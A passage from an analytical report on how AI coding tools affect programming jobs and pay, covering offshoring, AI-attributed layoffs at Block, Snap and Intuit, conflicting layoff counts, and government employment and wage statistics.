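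The figures don't distinguish between these explanations or show that AI created any of the jobs. Most of the decade passed before capable chatbots existed, so the doubling may largely reflect an older trend that AI has not yet interrupted. Slok also points to falling unemployment in India and the Philippines, but national unemployment is too broad to reveal job losses in one industry.

Call centres also differ from programming in ways that should protect them from automation for longer. A customer with a complicated complaint may insist on a human, while people generally don't mind whether a person or an AI agent wrote a program that works. An agent can also try a coding task several times before anyone looks at the result, but it has to respond to a caller immediately. The call-centre figures therefore make a collapse in offshore programming less certain, but they aren't a good guide to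 how fast one might happen.

### What earlier supplies of cheaper programmers did

American programmers have faced cheaper competitors before. Tambe and Hitt (2012), in *Now IT's "Personal"*, studied American firms that opened their own IT centres abroad. They classed jobs as easy to move abroad if they needed little personal contact or hands-on work. Firms with foreign centres had 8% less of their American IT workforce in these jobs, while firms without such centres had increased the proportion by 3%.

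The American jobs that best survived offshoring involved talking to people and working with equipment on site, which coding agents do badly. Someone who left routine coding in 2005 to escape Indian competition may now be better protected from AI as well, while the remaining coders face competition from both.

Skilled immigration provides better evidence of what happens to pay. *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the U.S.* (Bound, Khanna and Morales, 2017) models the American economy between 1994 and 2001, when foreign computer scientists arrived in large numbers. It estimates that without this immigration, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001, and 6.1% to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. Immigration also lowered prices and raised the output of IT goods by about 2%, so consumers and technology companies gained.

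A fall of a few per cent in pay is real but far from a collapse. Bound, Khanna and Morales estimate that the effect on employment is about twice as large, because some Americans who would have become programmers chose other careers. Salary figures for people still in the profession leave them out.

The comparison could overstate or understate the effect of offshore developers using AI. The immigrants were trained programmers who worked in the same offices as Americans, so they were closer substitutes than a remote team is, even with better tools. But visa limits capped their numbers, and nothing similar limits how many developers abroad can use an AI agent. The immigrants also arrived during the boom that upset Yourdon's forecast, and an equally large supply of cheaper programmers would probably reduce pay more when demand is growing slowly.

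## What lies behind layoffs attributed to AI

An employer can dismiss programmers because of AI even if AI can't do their work. A manager only has to believe that it can, or want a smaller payroll and use AI as a convenient reason. The writer Cory Doctorow has long argued this. In *AI can't do your job* (2025), a post on his blog Pluralistic, he blames salesmen for AI companies, who persuade managers to swap employees for chatbots that aren't up to the work.

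Doctorow also gives employers a financial motive for replacing workers. He says AI companies promise investors that an employer who replaces a worker will keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company (quoted in Willison, 2025). For a developer earning $150,000, each would get $75,000. Employers seem to have kept more than half so far. In Stevens's records of business spending, firms spent between three and thirty cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance labour. At those prices, a tool can save money even if it does much less than the person did.

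His premise is too strong for programming, where agents now finish a good deal of real work. But his argument also works in a weaker form, where employers cut more jobs than the tools justify. That differs from *AI washing*, which means attributing job cuts to AI when they have other causes. Managers who overestimate AI really are cutting jobs because of it, though they would announce the cuts in the same way as managers who are AI washing.

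### Block

Block, which runs the payment services Cash App and Square, announced in February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that AI tools "have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026). According to *Jack Dorsey's 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, Dorsey said less about jobs AI had already replaced than about what he expected it to do. He wrote that he could cut jobs gradually over months or years, or immediately.

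Block's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with its regulator, gives a more general reason for the cuts, which is to align the company's structure with its "operating model and strategic priorities". It mentions AI only in the standard warning about risks. Dorsey's letter is attached, but under terms that exempt it from one kind of legal liability for official filings. Companies routinely attach earnings letters on these terms, so the exemption doesn't show that Block doubted the letter's explanation.

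Block also had ordinary reasons to shrink. Its headcount grew from 4,000 at the end of 2019 to almost 13,000 at the end of 2023, according to Futurism's *Block Bloat*. The Decoder notes that Block capped headcount at 12,000 in November 2023, long before Dorsey offered AI as a reason. The company then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. By the time of the big layoff, its shares had fallen about 40% since the start of 2025, and an analyst told Bloomberg that the cuts had more to do with years of bloat than with AI.

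Dorsey admitted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic but said it had since corrected this. The figures partly support him. His target was gross profit of more than $2 million per employee, four times the pre-pandemic level. Block's 2025 gross profit works out at about $10.4 billion, or roughly $1 million per employee, so it was already making twice as much per person as before the pandemic. Some of that growth came from lending, which can expand without many extra staff, but overhiring alone explains the layoffs less well than critics suggest.

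It is hard to tell how many of the lost jobs were programming jobs. Fortune (2026) interviewed a woman who had joined Block only weeks earlier to build AI tools, on a team that automated tasks such as writing release notes. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Naoko Takeda, a Cash App data scientist who turned down a 75% pay rise and quit, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. These two accounts don't establish what the tools could do for Block's engineers.

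Block's later accounts give a rough idea of where the cuts fell. It expects the layoff to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, or a little over $200 million a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 its spending on product development, which includes engineers' pay, was $636 million. That was 11% less than a year earlier, as 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes. The drop comes to about $79 million, so well over half of the savings probably came from other departments. (A rising bill for AI tools could be hiding deeper cuts among engineers.)

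The Taiwanese report presents the same results as a sign that AI is doing the work of the staff who were cut. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reports that gross profit rose by 22% in that quarter and adjusted operating income nearly doubled, from $480 million to $923 million. But savings on the scale Block expects would account for nearly half of the rise in operating income, whatever AI contributed. Cash App's lending also helped, though it brought a 66% rise in losses on loans and payments. The expected savings would cover the layoff's $495 million cost in about seven months. A company that expects such savings has a good reason to cut staff even if its AI tools are mediocre, provided customers don't notice much difference.

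Dorsey had argued for a single large cut, saying that repeated cuts destroy morale. In November, Block made more job cuts, this time in customer operations, risk operations and content, none of which mainly writes software. Baller Alert, citing Business Insider, says the notice to staff mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" without naming AI.

### Snap and Intuit

In April 2026 Snap, the maker of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had just campaigned for cost cuts, that the shares had fallen by more than 30% that year, and that Snap has lost money every full year since it went public in 2017. They add that about 150 of the cuts were in the augmented reality division, across many kinds of job. They argue that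 if AI had taken over coding, Snap should have lost programmers throughout the company.

That is a good test, but they apply it to only 150 of the 1,000 jobs. The investor's campaign is stronger evidence, because it gives Snap a reason to cut jobs in April with or without AI. But a company under pressure to save money will look for the jobs it can most easily do without, and AI may have influenced which jobs those were.

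Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, announced about 3,000 cuts in May along with deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists linked the cuts to the deals, but the chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI". He said the company was removing layers of management and jobs that mostly involved coordinating other people. When Amazon made large cuts in 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also said they weren't really driven by AI, at least not yet.

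Narayanan and Kapoor say they found a similar mismatch in every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined. They were arguing that AI won't replace software engineers, and three well-known companies are a small sample. But none of the three said it would fill the lost jobs with cheaper workers, such as beginners, contractors abroad or staff from other departments, though they could have done so without announcing it.

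### Cutting before the tools are ready

The best evidence that employers cut staff because of what they expect AI to do is a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, published in January 2026. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, 21% said their organisations had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Tom's Hardware dates the survey to December 2025, when coding agents had been on sale to large companies for only a few months, so that share may well be higher now.

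The research firm Forrester asks companies preparing layoffs they attribute to AI whether they have a tested AI application ready to take over the jobs. Nine times out of ten, they haven't started on one, according to J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the firm.

Executives may overrate AI without a salesman's help. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, says chief executives are especially likely to do so because they can build a quick prototype themselves and never see the 90% of the work that turns it into a product. This resembles Rohde's "capability masking", except that the executive has seen the tool succeed, though only at the easiest part of the job.

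Cutting jobs early isn't always a mistake. Kristina McElheran, who studies management at the University of Toronto, told Bloomberg that a company sometimes has to do something big and irreversible before everyone accepts a new direction. Agents also improved a great deal during 2026. An employer who cut programmers in February because of what AI might do by November would have acted before AI could replace them, but the forecast would perhaps have been half right.

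The early results for employers are poor. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) compared millions of employees' reviews of their companies with financial results and hundreds of announcements of layoffs and AI investments. They found that layoffs made staff more hostile to AI, and that staff attitudes were among the best predictors of whether AI made a company more productive. Angelo (2026) reports that in a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 80% reported job cuts, but the cuts did not correlate with higher returns. The first study is more useful because it relies less on what executives say about themselves. Neither covers programmers separately, and companies that were already in trouble may have had both unhappy staff and weak results.

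### Why the counts disagree

Several organisations have tried to count the jobs lost to AI, and their answers are wildly different.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Harvard Business Review* survey, December 2025 | Executives who say AI led to large cuts | 21% in anticipation of AI, 2% because of AI in use |
| New York layoff notices, March 2025 to late May 2026 | Workers whose employer ticked a box for technology or automation | 46 of about 25,000 |
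| Goldman Sachs, May 2023 to October 2026 | Announced layoffs that the company attributed to AI | 208,000 |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026 | Announced cuts for which employers cited AI | 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October |

The survey counts executives rather than jobs, so a company that cut fifty people can weigh as much as one that cut five thousand, and the results can't be converted into a number of workers.

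New York requires employers with at least 50 staff to give notice when they lay off 25 or more people, or a third of the workforce, at one site, as SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* explains. Since March 2025 the notice form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer who ticks the box must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and National Law Review reports that none ticked it. By late May 2026 one company had, the coffee company Nespresso, in a notice covering 46 workers.

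According to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman's economists count a layoff only when the company announces it and names AI as the reason. They accept the company's explanation, so their total of 208,000 layoffs includes any that companies wrongly blame on AI, a practice called AI washing. It excludes jobs lost when people leave and aren't replaced. The total averages about 5,000 layoffs a month over 42 months, across all occupations.

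Challenger, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, also relies on what employers say. In May 2026 employers blamed AI for about 40% of the cuts it counted. In New York's notices the share was 0.2%. Differences in which layoffs qualify can't explain a gap that large, but incentives might. Blaming AI rather than weak sales in a press release makes a company look modern instead of badly run. In a survey by the careers site Resume Templates, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI because it is received better than money troubles. Companies have nobody to impress on an official form, and *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), published by the software company Onwards HR, quotes its head, Sarah Rodehorst, who sees "real reputational risk" in naming AI. AI's part in layoffs is therefore probably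 smaller than the press releases suggest but larger than the forms show.

An honest employer could also give different answers in the two places. If it dismisses people because it expects AI to do their work next year, it can tell investors that AI is the reason and still doubt that any technology it already uses "contributed".

Investors don't always reward layoffs. Block's shares rose 15% on the day after its announcement, but Goldman's analysts found that shares had recently fallen by an average of 2% after layoff announcements, and by more when companies described the cuts as restructuring, according to Slashdot's *Wall Street Has Stopped Rewarding 'Strategic' Layoffs*. Managers may still expect layoffs to raise their share price, especially after seeing Block's rise.

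The monthly figures are another reason to distrust employers' explanations. Between May and October 2026, the cuts Challenger could tie to AI fell by 97%, while the tools improved and more companies adopted them. A few big announcements can dominate any one month, so some of the drop is noise. But if the tools' abilities were driving these layoffs, such a large drop would be unlikely. Economic conditions have since overtaken AI as the reason employers most often give for their 2026 cuts.

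A company may also attribute layoffs to AI when it is cutting jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, argues that companies are moving the budget for these jobs to AI, whether or not AI is taking over the work. A programmer laid off to pay for data centres has lost a job because of AI, but neither an AI tool nor a cheaper worker has replaced them.

An ordinary reason for a layoff doesn't rule out automation as another cause. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A company might discover in a good year that it could manage with fewer programmers, but wait until sales fall to lay off the ones it doesn't need. Critics would then call the layoff AI washing, but they would be partly wrong.

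### Do employers hire people back?

If employers cut jobs that AI can't do, they should eventually have to fill them again. Forrester has forecast that they will refill many of these jobs offshore or at lower pay. Employers that tried to replace staff with AI would then end up replacing them with cheaper workers, and AI would have served mainly as an excuse for dismissing the expensive staff.

Employers sometimes reverse their cuts, but Bussewitz (2026) writes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* that it is "hard to know" how often. The payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive decided that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because its AI tools for quality control had disappointed. Ford turned to experienced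 people, which is the opposite of what Forrester forecast.

Surveys suggest that companies often rehire workers they laid off because of AI. International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) reports that 52% of workers in the United States and Britain had come across colleagues who returned after losing a job to AI, and that those who return often ask for higher pay and more security. But many workers can come across the same returning colleague, so the 52% figure is weak evidence of the share of lost jobs that come back. The numbers are clearer at Block, where about four of the 4,000 laid-off workers had returned within three weeks, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). The company told one of them that the layoff had been a clerical error.

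None of this measures what Forrester predicted, which would require following individual jobs and recording who fills them, where and at what pay. The flat or falling offshore share among Deel's customers is weak evidence against the forecast.

### Motives when nobody is dismissed

The layoff evidence supports Doctorow's weaker claim fairly well. Employers have cut jobs before they had tools to do the work, and Snap and Block were under pressure to save money before their layoffs were attributed to AI. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that these employers wanted cheaper programmers.

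But companies have mostly adjusted by hiring fewer beginners rather than by laying people off. They don't issue press releases or file notices about jobs they decide not to advertise. Fortune (2025) reports Goldman's finding that companies which discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply in 2025. AI may have led them to hire less, or they may have been hiring less already and mentioned AI because it made them look good.

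AI washing can't explain the fall in hiring that Raymond and Dillon traced to the timing of GitHub reviews. But managers may have stopped hiring juniors because they believed in Copilot, without having measured what it saved. Distinguishing between belief and measured savings as the reason would require data on what the smaller teams went on to produce and whether managers who had acted on belief had to start hiring again.

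## Total programming jobs and pay

The effect on total programming jobs depends on the balance between layoffs and hiring. Jobs and pay have to be considered together to tell apart three possible effects of language models. If models replace programmers directly, both should fall. If models let cheaper, less skilled workers produce code, more people should write code but skilled programmers' pay should fall. If models complement programmers, both should rise.

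Employers rarely cut the salaries of current employees, so a drop in demand may reduce hiring for a year or two before it affects pay.

### More software and more developers

*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, by the Boston University economist Bessen (2026), gives the most optimistic account of the totals. It counts 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in 2022.

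Bessen accepts that developers now produce more. Output per developer, measured as the price-adjusted value of American software output divided by the number of developers, grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. But total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year. If output rises by 9.3% and each developer produces 6.0% more, employers need about 3% more developers (1.093 ÷ 1.06).

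The figures aren't fully consistent. Adding 400,000 developers to a base of about 2.1 million means growth closer to 5.5% a year than 3%, and Bessen doesn't make clear which years the 9.3% covers. Bessen also calls the evidence preliminary, since three years is a short time to detect a change in productivity.

The longer history is more persuasive. Between 2003 and 2025, developers' output per person rose by 150% as they gained automated testing, cloud computing and free open-source code. Employers still hired more developers, because software became cheaper and better and people found new uses for it. Bessen sees no reason why a further 50% gain from AI should reduce developer employment.

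### How strongly demand has to respond

Whether a 50% rise in developers' productivity creates or destroys jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. If each developer produces 1.5 times as much, a piece of software takes a third less labour. Suppose its price also falls by a third. With an elasticity of *ε*, sales are 1.5^*ε* times what they were, and the number of developers needed is 1.5^*ε* / 1.5 times what it was.

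| Price elasticity of demand | Sales after a 50% productivity gain | Jobs after a 50% gain | Jobs if productivity rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% | −55% |
| 1 | +50% | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | +84% | +22% | +124% |

Better tools therefore make job gains larger if demand is elastic (elasticity above 1) and job losses larger if it isn't.

The table also assumes that customers get the whole saving. In practice, AI tools cost money, wages are only part of the price of software, and companies may keep some of the saving as profit. If the price falls by a sixth instead of a third, an elasticity of 1.5 raises sales by only 31%, and jobs fall by 12%. The elasticity would have to be about 2.2 for the number of jobs to stay the same.

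Nobody in this debate has a good estimate of the elasticity. Bessen's growth rates would imply about 1.5 if prices had fallen in step with productivity and cheaper software were the only reason people bought more. But they also bought more because they got smartphones, moved their businesses online and had more money to spend. An elasticity of 0.5, plus about 6% a year of extra demand from such causes, would have produced the same growth in output and jobs.

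Those two explanations of the past lead to opposite forecasts. Suppose AI raises productivity growth from 6% to 13% a year. If the elasticity is 1.5 and nothing else drives demand, job growth doubles from 3% to 6% a year. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the other causes keep adding 6% a year, job growth stops. Decades of rising employment are weaker evidence that jobs are safe than they appear, because the tools have never improved this fast.

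Demand can also become less elastic over time. In the nineteenth century, machines removed most of the labour from making cloth. Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and the number of textile workers grew for over a century. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had full closets and factories were already using textiles for many things besides clothing, so further price cuts added few sales and employment fell. Bessen describes a similar rise and fall in steel and car making employment.

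Bessen says the growth in software jobs could end if customers stopped wanting new or better products, or if AI came to produce software without human labour. Bessen expects neither soon, because people still have to design products and verify that they work. That is a reasonable forecast for the near future, but employment can fall well before software needs no human labour. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, employment starts falling as soon as productivity rises, unless something else increases demand.

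### Why counts of 2.5 million and 1.7 million both circulate

Many articles give the number of American software developers as 1.7 million, rather than Bessen's 2.5 million. The lower figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers that counted 1,687,890 in May 2025. Bessen's figure almost certainly comes from the government's monthly household survey, which asks people what work they or their relatives do.

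The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, but they explain very little of the gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes them in its occupational outlook and still counts only about 1,717,800 developers. Most of the gap must come from differences in how workers and employers classify jobs. Someone who reports being a software developer in the household survey may appear in the employer's records as a systems analyst or an IT manager.

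The employer survey combines answers from six rounds over three years, so its May 2025 figures include some answers from November 2022. Combining rounds makes the figures precise but slow to show changes. The household survey comes out every month but uses a much smaller sample.

The direction of each count matters more than its level, and mixing the two counts would be seriously misleading. Comparing the household figure for 2022 (about 2.1 million) with the employer figure for 2025 would make it look as if 400,000 jobs had disappeared.

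### Growth among developers, losses among programmers

The employer survey separates occupations that people often lump together. The table compares its May 2025 results with those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023).

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2022 | Jobs, May 2025 | Change in jobs | Change in average pay |
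|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,534,790 | 1,687,890 | +10% | +11% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 97,350 | 113,330 | +16% | +15% |
| Software testers | 196,420 | 186,740 | −5% | +5% |
| Web developers | 88,620 | 70,190 | −21% | +13% |
| Computer programmers | 132,740 | 92,230 | −31% | +2% |
| All five | 2,049,920 | 2,150,380 | +5% | +12% |

(Pay is before inflation. Average pay across all American occupations rose by 13% over the same period.)

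Together, the five occupations gained about 100,000 jobs, and their combined wages rose by 17%, from about $256 billion to $301 billion. If language models had directly replaced programmers on a large scale, total wages should have fallen, but they had not as of May 2025.

But nearly all the growth came early. The five occupations already had 2,176,710 jobs in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2024), so they lost about 26,000 over the next two years. The number of software developers rose by 8% in the year to May 2023 but by only 2% over the next two years, about the same rate as total American employment, which grew by 2.4%. Because each count combines three years of survey answers, the slowdown may have begun somewhat earlier than these dates suggest.

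Computer programmers, who mostly turn other people's designs into code, had the worst of it. They lost almost a third of their jobs, and their pay fell well behind everyone else's. Falling jobs and weak pay together are what a drop in demand should produce. But demand for this kind of work was falling long before language models. *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* lists 457,320 programmers, and by 2017 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 247,690. From 2017 to 2022 the number fell by about 12% a year, and from 2022 to 2025 by about 11% a year. AI may have kept the decline going, but there is no sign that it sped it up. (The government revised its list of occupations between 2017 and 2022, which may account for part of the earlier fall.)

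Even if all 40,000 missing programmers became developers, if only in title, developers would still have gained more than 110,000 jobs from elsewhere.

The Bureau expects the number of developers to grow by another 10% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. That is about 1% a year, a third of the pace between 2022 and 2025. Like most ten-year forecasts, this one extends known trends, and it is a weak guide to the effects of tools that barely existed when the employers were surveyed.

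### The half-million missing coders

The number of programming jobs can keep growing even if AI slows that growth. Two Federal Reserve economists tried to measure any such effect by estimating how many people would be coding now if coding jobs had grown as fast as the industries that employ coders.

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) defines "coders" as workers in the occupations where programming matters most, based on the government's 1-to-5 ratings of how important the skill is in each job. Coders made up 3.7% of American employment in 2022. A little over a third of them were software developers, and the rest included database administrators, web developers and physicists. In the household survey, the number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year until November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards.

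To check whether that slowdown simply reflected a slump in the technology industry, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders each industry would have employed if coders had grown at the same rate as its other staff. For example, if a bank has 100 coders and 900 other employees, and the other staff grow by 5%, it should then have 105 coders. If it has only 102, the three missing jobs suggest that something affected coders in particular. They added up these gaps across industries and found that, relative to this benchmark, growth in coding jobs slowed by about 3.2 percentage points a year after ChatGPT's release. Over three years, that comes to roughly 500,000 jobs.

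People often overstate this result by calling it the effect of AI on software developers. The estimate covers a much wider group, and it changes little when Crane and Soto exclude software developers. They also warn against treating it as a simple causal effect, and they do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the missing coders would have found other work, perhaps in management jobs that still use their coding skills.

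Several checks support AI as an explanation. The slowdown remains when Crane and Soto leave out the pandemic. Workers in the occupations least exposed to AI show no comparable slowdown in most versions of the test. Coders also fell behind in industries that employ few of them, where the change in the tax treatment of software salaries should have mattered less.

Other checks are less reassuring. When Crane and Soto made the group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. A test dated the change in trend to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, though they suspect the test failed to separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of AI. On their charts, the gap becomes large only in mid-2024, which is plausible if employers adopted AI slowly but fits less well with a break in November 2022.

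A deeper limitation of the benchmark is that it doesn't account for industry growth caused by the technology itself. After cash machines spread, the number of bank tellers stayed about the same, because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Crane and Soto's method still shows a large loss, because tellers became a smaller share of a growing industry. Likewise, if AI helps a software company grow and hire more sales staff, the method would count the shortfall in coders as a loss but leave out AI's contribution to the growth.

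Even with these doubts, the result fits poorly with Bessen's argument. If demand for software were strongly elastic, faster productivity growth should have sped up the hiring of coders, but hiring slowed. Crane and Soto suggest that both could hold if demand responds weakly at first and strongly later, since businesses need time to think of new products and build them. Programmers would then see the losses first and the gains after some years, and for now the data would look the same as if no gains were coming.

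SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, also says that coding-heavy occupations are still growing, but more slowly. Bessen's record total is therefore compatible with the shortfall of coders, because more people program for a living than in 2022, but probably fewer than if the earlier trend had continued.

### Job openings in late 2026

Employment figures from early 2026 can't show the full effect of coding agents, which many companies adopted that year. Data on job openings are more recent. Crane and Soto note that developer openings on the jobs site Indeed fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023. Openings then stayed roughly flat until early 2026, when they rose slightly.

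The recovery at technology companies has since faded. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses a database of openings at more than 9,000 such companies worldwide. Engineering openings grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025 but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and were lower in November than in March. This is the first stall in Rachitsky's five reports.

Hiring looks weaker than job openings. A second database, which tracks people's job changes, shows that American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026. Hiring has fallen every year since its 2022 peak of 239,000. Since January 2024, it has fallen by 17%, while openings have risen by 44%.

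Rachitsky thinks this means good engineers are becoming harder to hire. That is possible, but a shortage should push up pay, and there is little sign of that. Two other explanations seem at least as likely. The data cover openings worldwide but only American hires, so some of the new openings may be in other countries. Companies may also advertise jobs they don't urgently want to fill. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors mention research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more openings with less intention of filling them.

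The number of developers can reach a record even when hiring has halved, because fewer people are leaving. A company that hires 20 developers a year and loses 15 grows by five. If it hires only ten but loses nine, it still grows by one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that both hiring and departures have slowed across the economy since 2022. This slowdown suits people who already have jobs and hurts those trying to get one. The drop in departures helps explain how large companies could cut junior hiring so sharply without shrinking their technical staff.

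Openings for product managers have risen by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers, and product managers' share of hiring across five core technology roles grew from 16% in 2021 to 21%. If AI has made coding cheaper than deciding what to code, employers should want more product managers relative to engineers. The same shift would occur if product managers were using agents to build things that engineers used to build, and counts of openings aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

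One hopeful sign for engineers is that openings for technology recruiters have almost quadrupled since the middle of 2023. Companies seldom hire recruiters unless they plan to hire other people, but those people may not be engineers, since Rachitsky finds that most of the growth in technology jobs is now outside software.

### Pay has barely moved

Pay so far shows no sign that cheaper workers with AI tools are undercutting skilled programmers, although that is where the effect should be most visible. Software developers' average pay rose by 11% between May 2022 and May 2025, slightly less than the 13% for all workers. From 2023 to 2025 it rose by 7.2%, slightly more than the overall 6.6%. The typical developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, well over twice the median for all occupations.

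Average pay can hide a fall in developers' pay if employers stop hiring beginners, because the remaining developers earn more than beginners do. The effect is probably small here. A hypothetical company with 80 senior developers earning $160,000 and 20 juniors earning $100,000 has average pay of $148,000. If four juniors leave and aren't replaced, the average rises 1.4% to $150,000 without anyone getting a raise. A shift like this could hide a slight decline in developers' pay, but it is too small to hide a collapse.

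Brynjolfsson and colleagues dealt with the problem by following the same people over time in payroll records that run to June 2026. Among workers who stayed with one employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, for both young and older workers. They also looked at starting salaries, which should react first because employers can lower them without cutting anyone's pay. Young recruits' starting pay had no obvious connection with exposure to AI. Older recruits' starting pay rose modestly faster in the more exposed occupations, as one would expect if AI made experience more valuable. All of these differences are small compared with the gap in young people's employment.

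Software developers are a slight exception. For several years after ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference has since narrowed. The faster growth may mean only that companies stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. It does not support the idea that employers are filling programming jobs with low-paid young people.

These records cover only base salaries, but software engineers often receive a good part of their pay as bonuses and company shares. An employer can spend less on engineers by granting fewer shares, without changing salaries. The official wage figures also omit most bonuses. Total pay could therefore have fallen considerably without the drop appearing in any of these sources.

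Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages around 2022 either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that pay may respond late, in which case demand could have fallen somewhat while pay held steady. They also suggest, following Autor and Thompson, that AI may be taking over expert tasks in some jobs and inexpert ones in others, with opposite effects on pay. But after more than three years, a large supply of cheap substitutes should at least have lowered starting salaries. There is also little sign in pay that AI has made skilled programmers much more valuable, as it could when code and human judgement are poor replacements for each other. A programmer whose work had become twice as valuable should be getting unusually large raises, and the average developer isn't.

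Freelancers' pay is easier to change because clients set a new price for each project. A drop in what programmers charge for the same job would be the best early warning of a fall in pay, but the Upwork studies don't isolate those prices.

A job can also get worse at the same salary. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, examined about 17 million work tickets (short descriptions used to assign tasks) from 500 companies. Engineers whose companies bought Copilot or Cursor did not move on to planning and working with colleagues, contrary to many people's predictions. Before the purchase, 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks were of the kind AI helps with most, such as reorganising code or changing a screen layout, and that share rose by one percentage point afterwards.

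Chen and Stratton conclude that the tools increase demand for coding rather than free engineers for higher-level work. A one-point change is too small to show much of an increase, but it is good evidence against a large shift towards planning. Companies seem to have found more coding for their engineers to do, since coding's share of tasks didn't shrink as the work got faster. The study doesn't count hours, and tickets don't record planning that happens in conversation. It covers only tools that work alongside the engineer, and agents that complete whole tickets on their own could change the mix much more.

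### Whether software by non-developers replaces paid work

When a marketing manager builds a dashboard with an AI agent, a developer loses work only if the company would otherwise have paid a developer to build it. The same is true of the apps, scripts and websites that people now make for themselves.

Web developers are the programmers most likely to have lost work to AI, because a small company's website is among the easiest things to build with it. Employment of web developers fell by 4% in the year to May 2023 and by a further 18% over the next two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Web Developers and Digital Designers* says AI may let workers in other occupations do basic web development, and gives this as one reason for slower growth. The Bureau expects web development jobs to grow by 4% over ten years, down from the 9% it expected two years earlier.

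Web developers' pay still kept up with the national average. If untrained people were undercutting all web developers, that pay should have fallen behind. Perhaps they took only the simplest, lowest-paid jobs, and losing those raised the average. But web developers using AI also need less time for each site, and that alone could explain the fall in jobs. Either way, the loss is about 18,000 jobs, or 1% of the five occupations' total.

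App store data suggest that much of the other software is new, since the surge in new iPhone apps brought no rise in the total number of ratings. Developers are unlikely to have lost many paying customers to apps that almost nobody uses. But the figures don't show who made the apps, and professionals using agents probably made many of them. The figures also leave out the software that matters most here, the internal tools that companies used to pay for, where a script with only one user may replace a contractor.

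A rough calculation shows how many jobs might be lost. About a million people outside software development used Codex weekly in June 2026. If each built something every month that would take a developer a day, which is a generous assumption, they would do the work of about 52,000 developers, at 230 working days a year. If employers would have paid for one in ten of these programs, the loss would be about 5,200 jobs, or 0.3% of US software developers even if all the users were American. But the number of such users was growing quickly, and if it rose tenfold while each person built the same amount, the loss would reach 3%.
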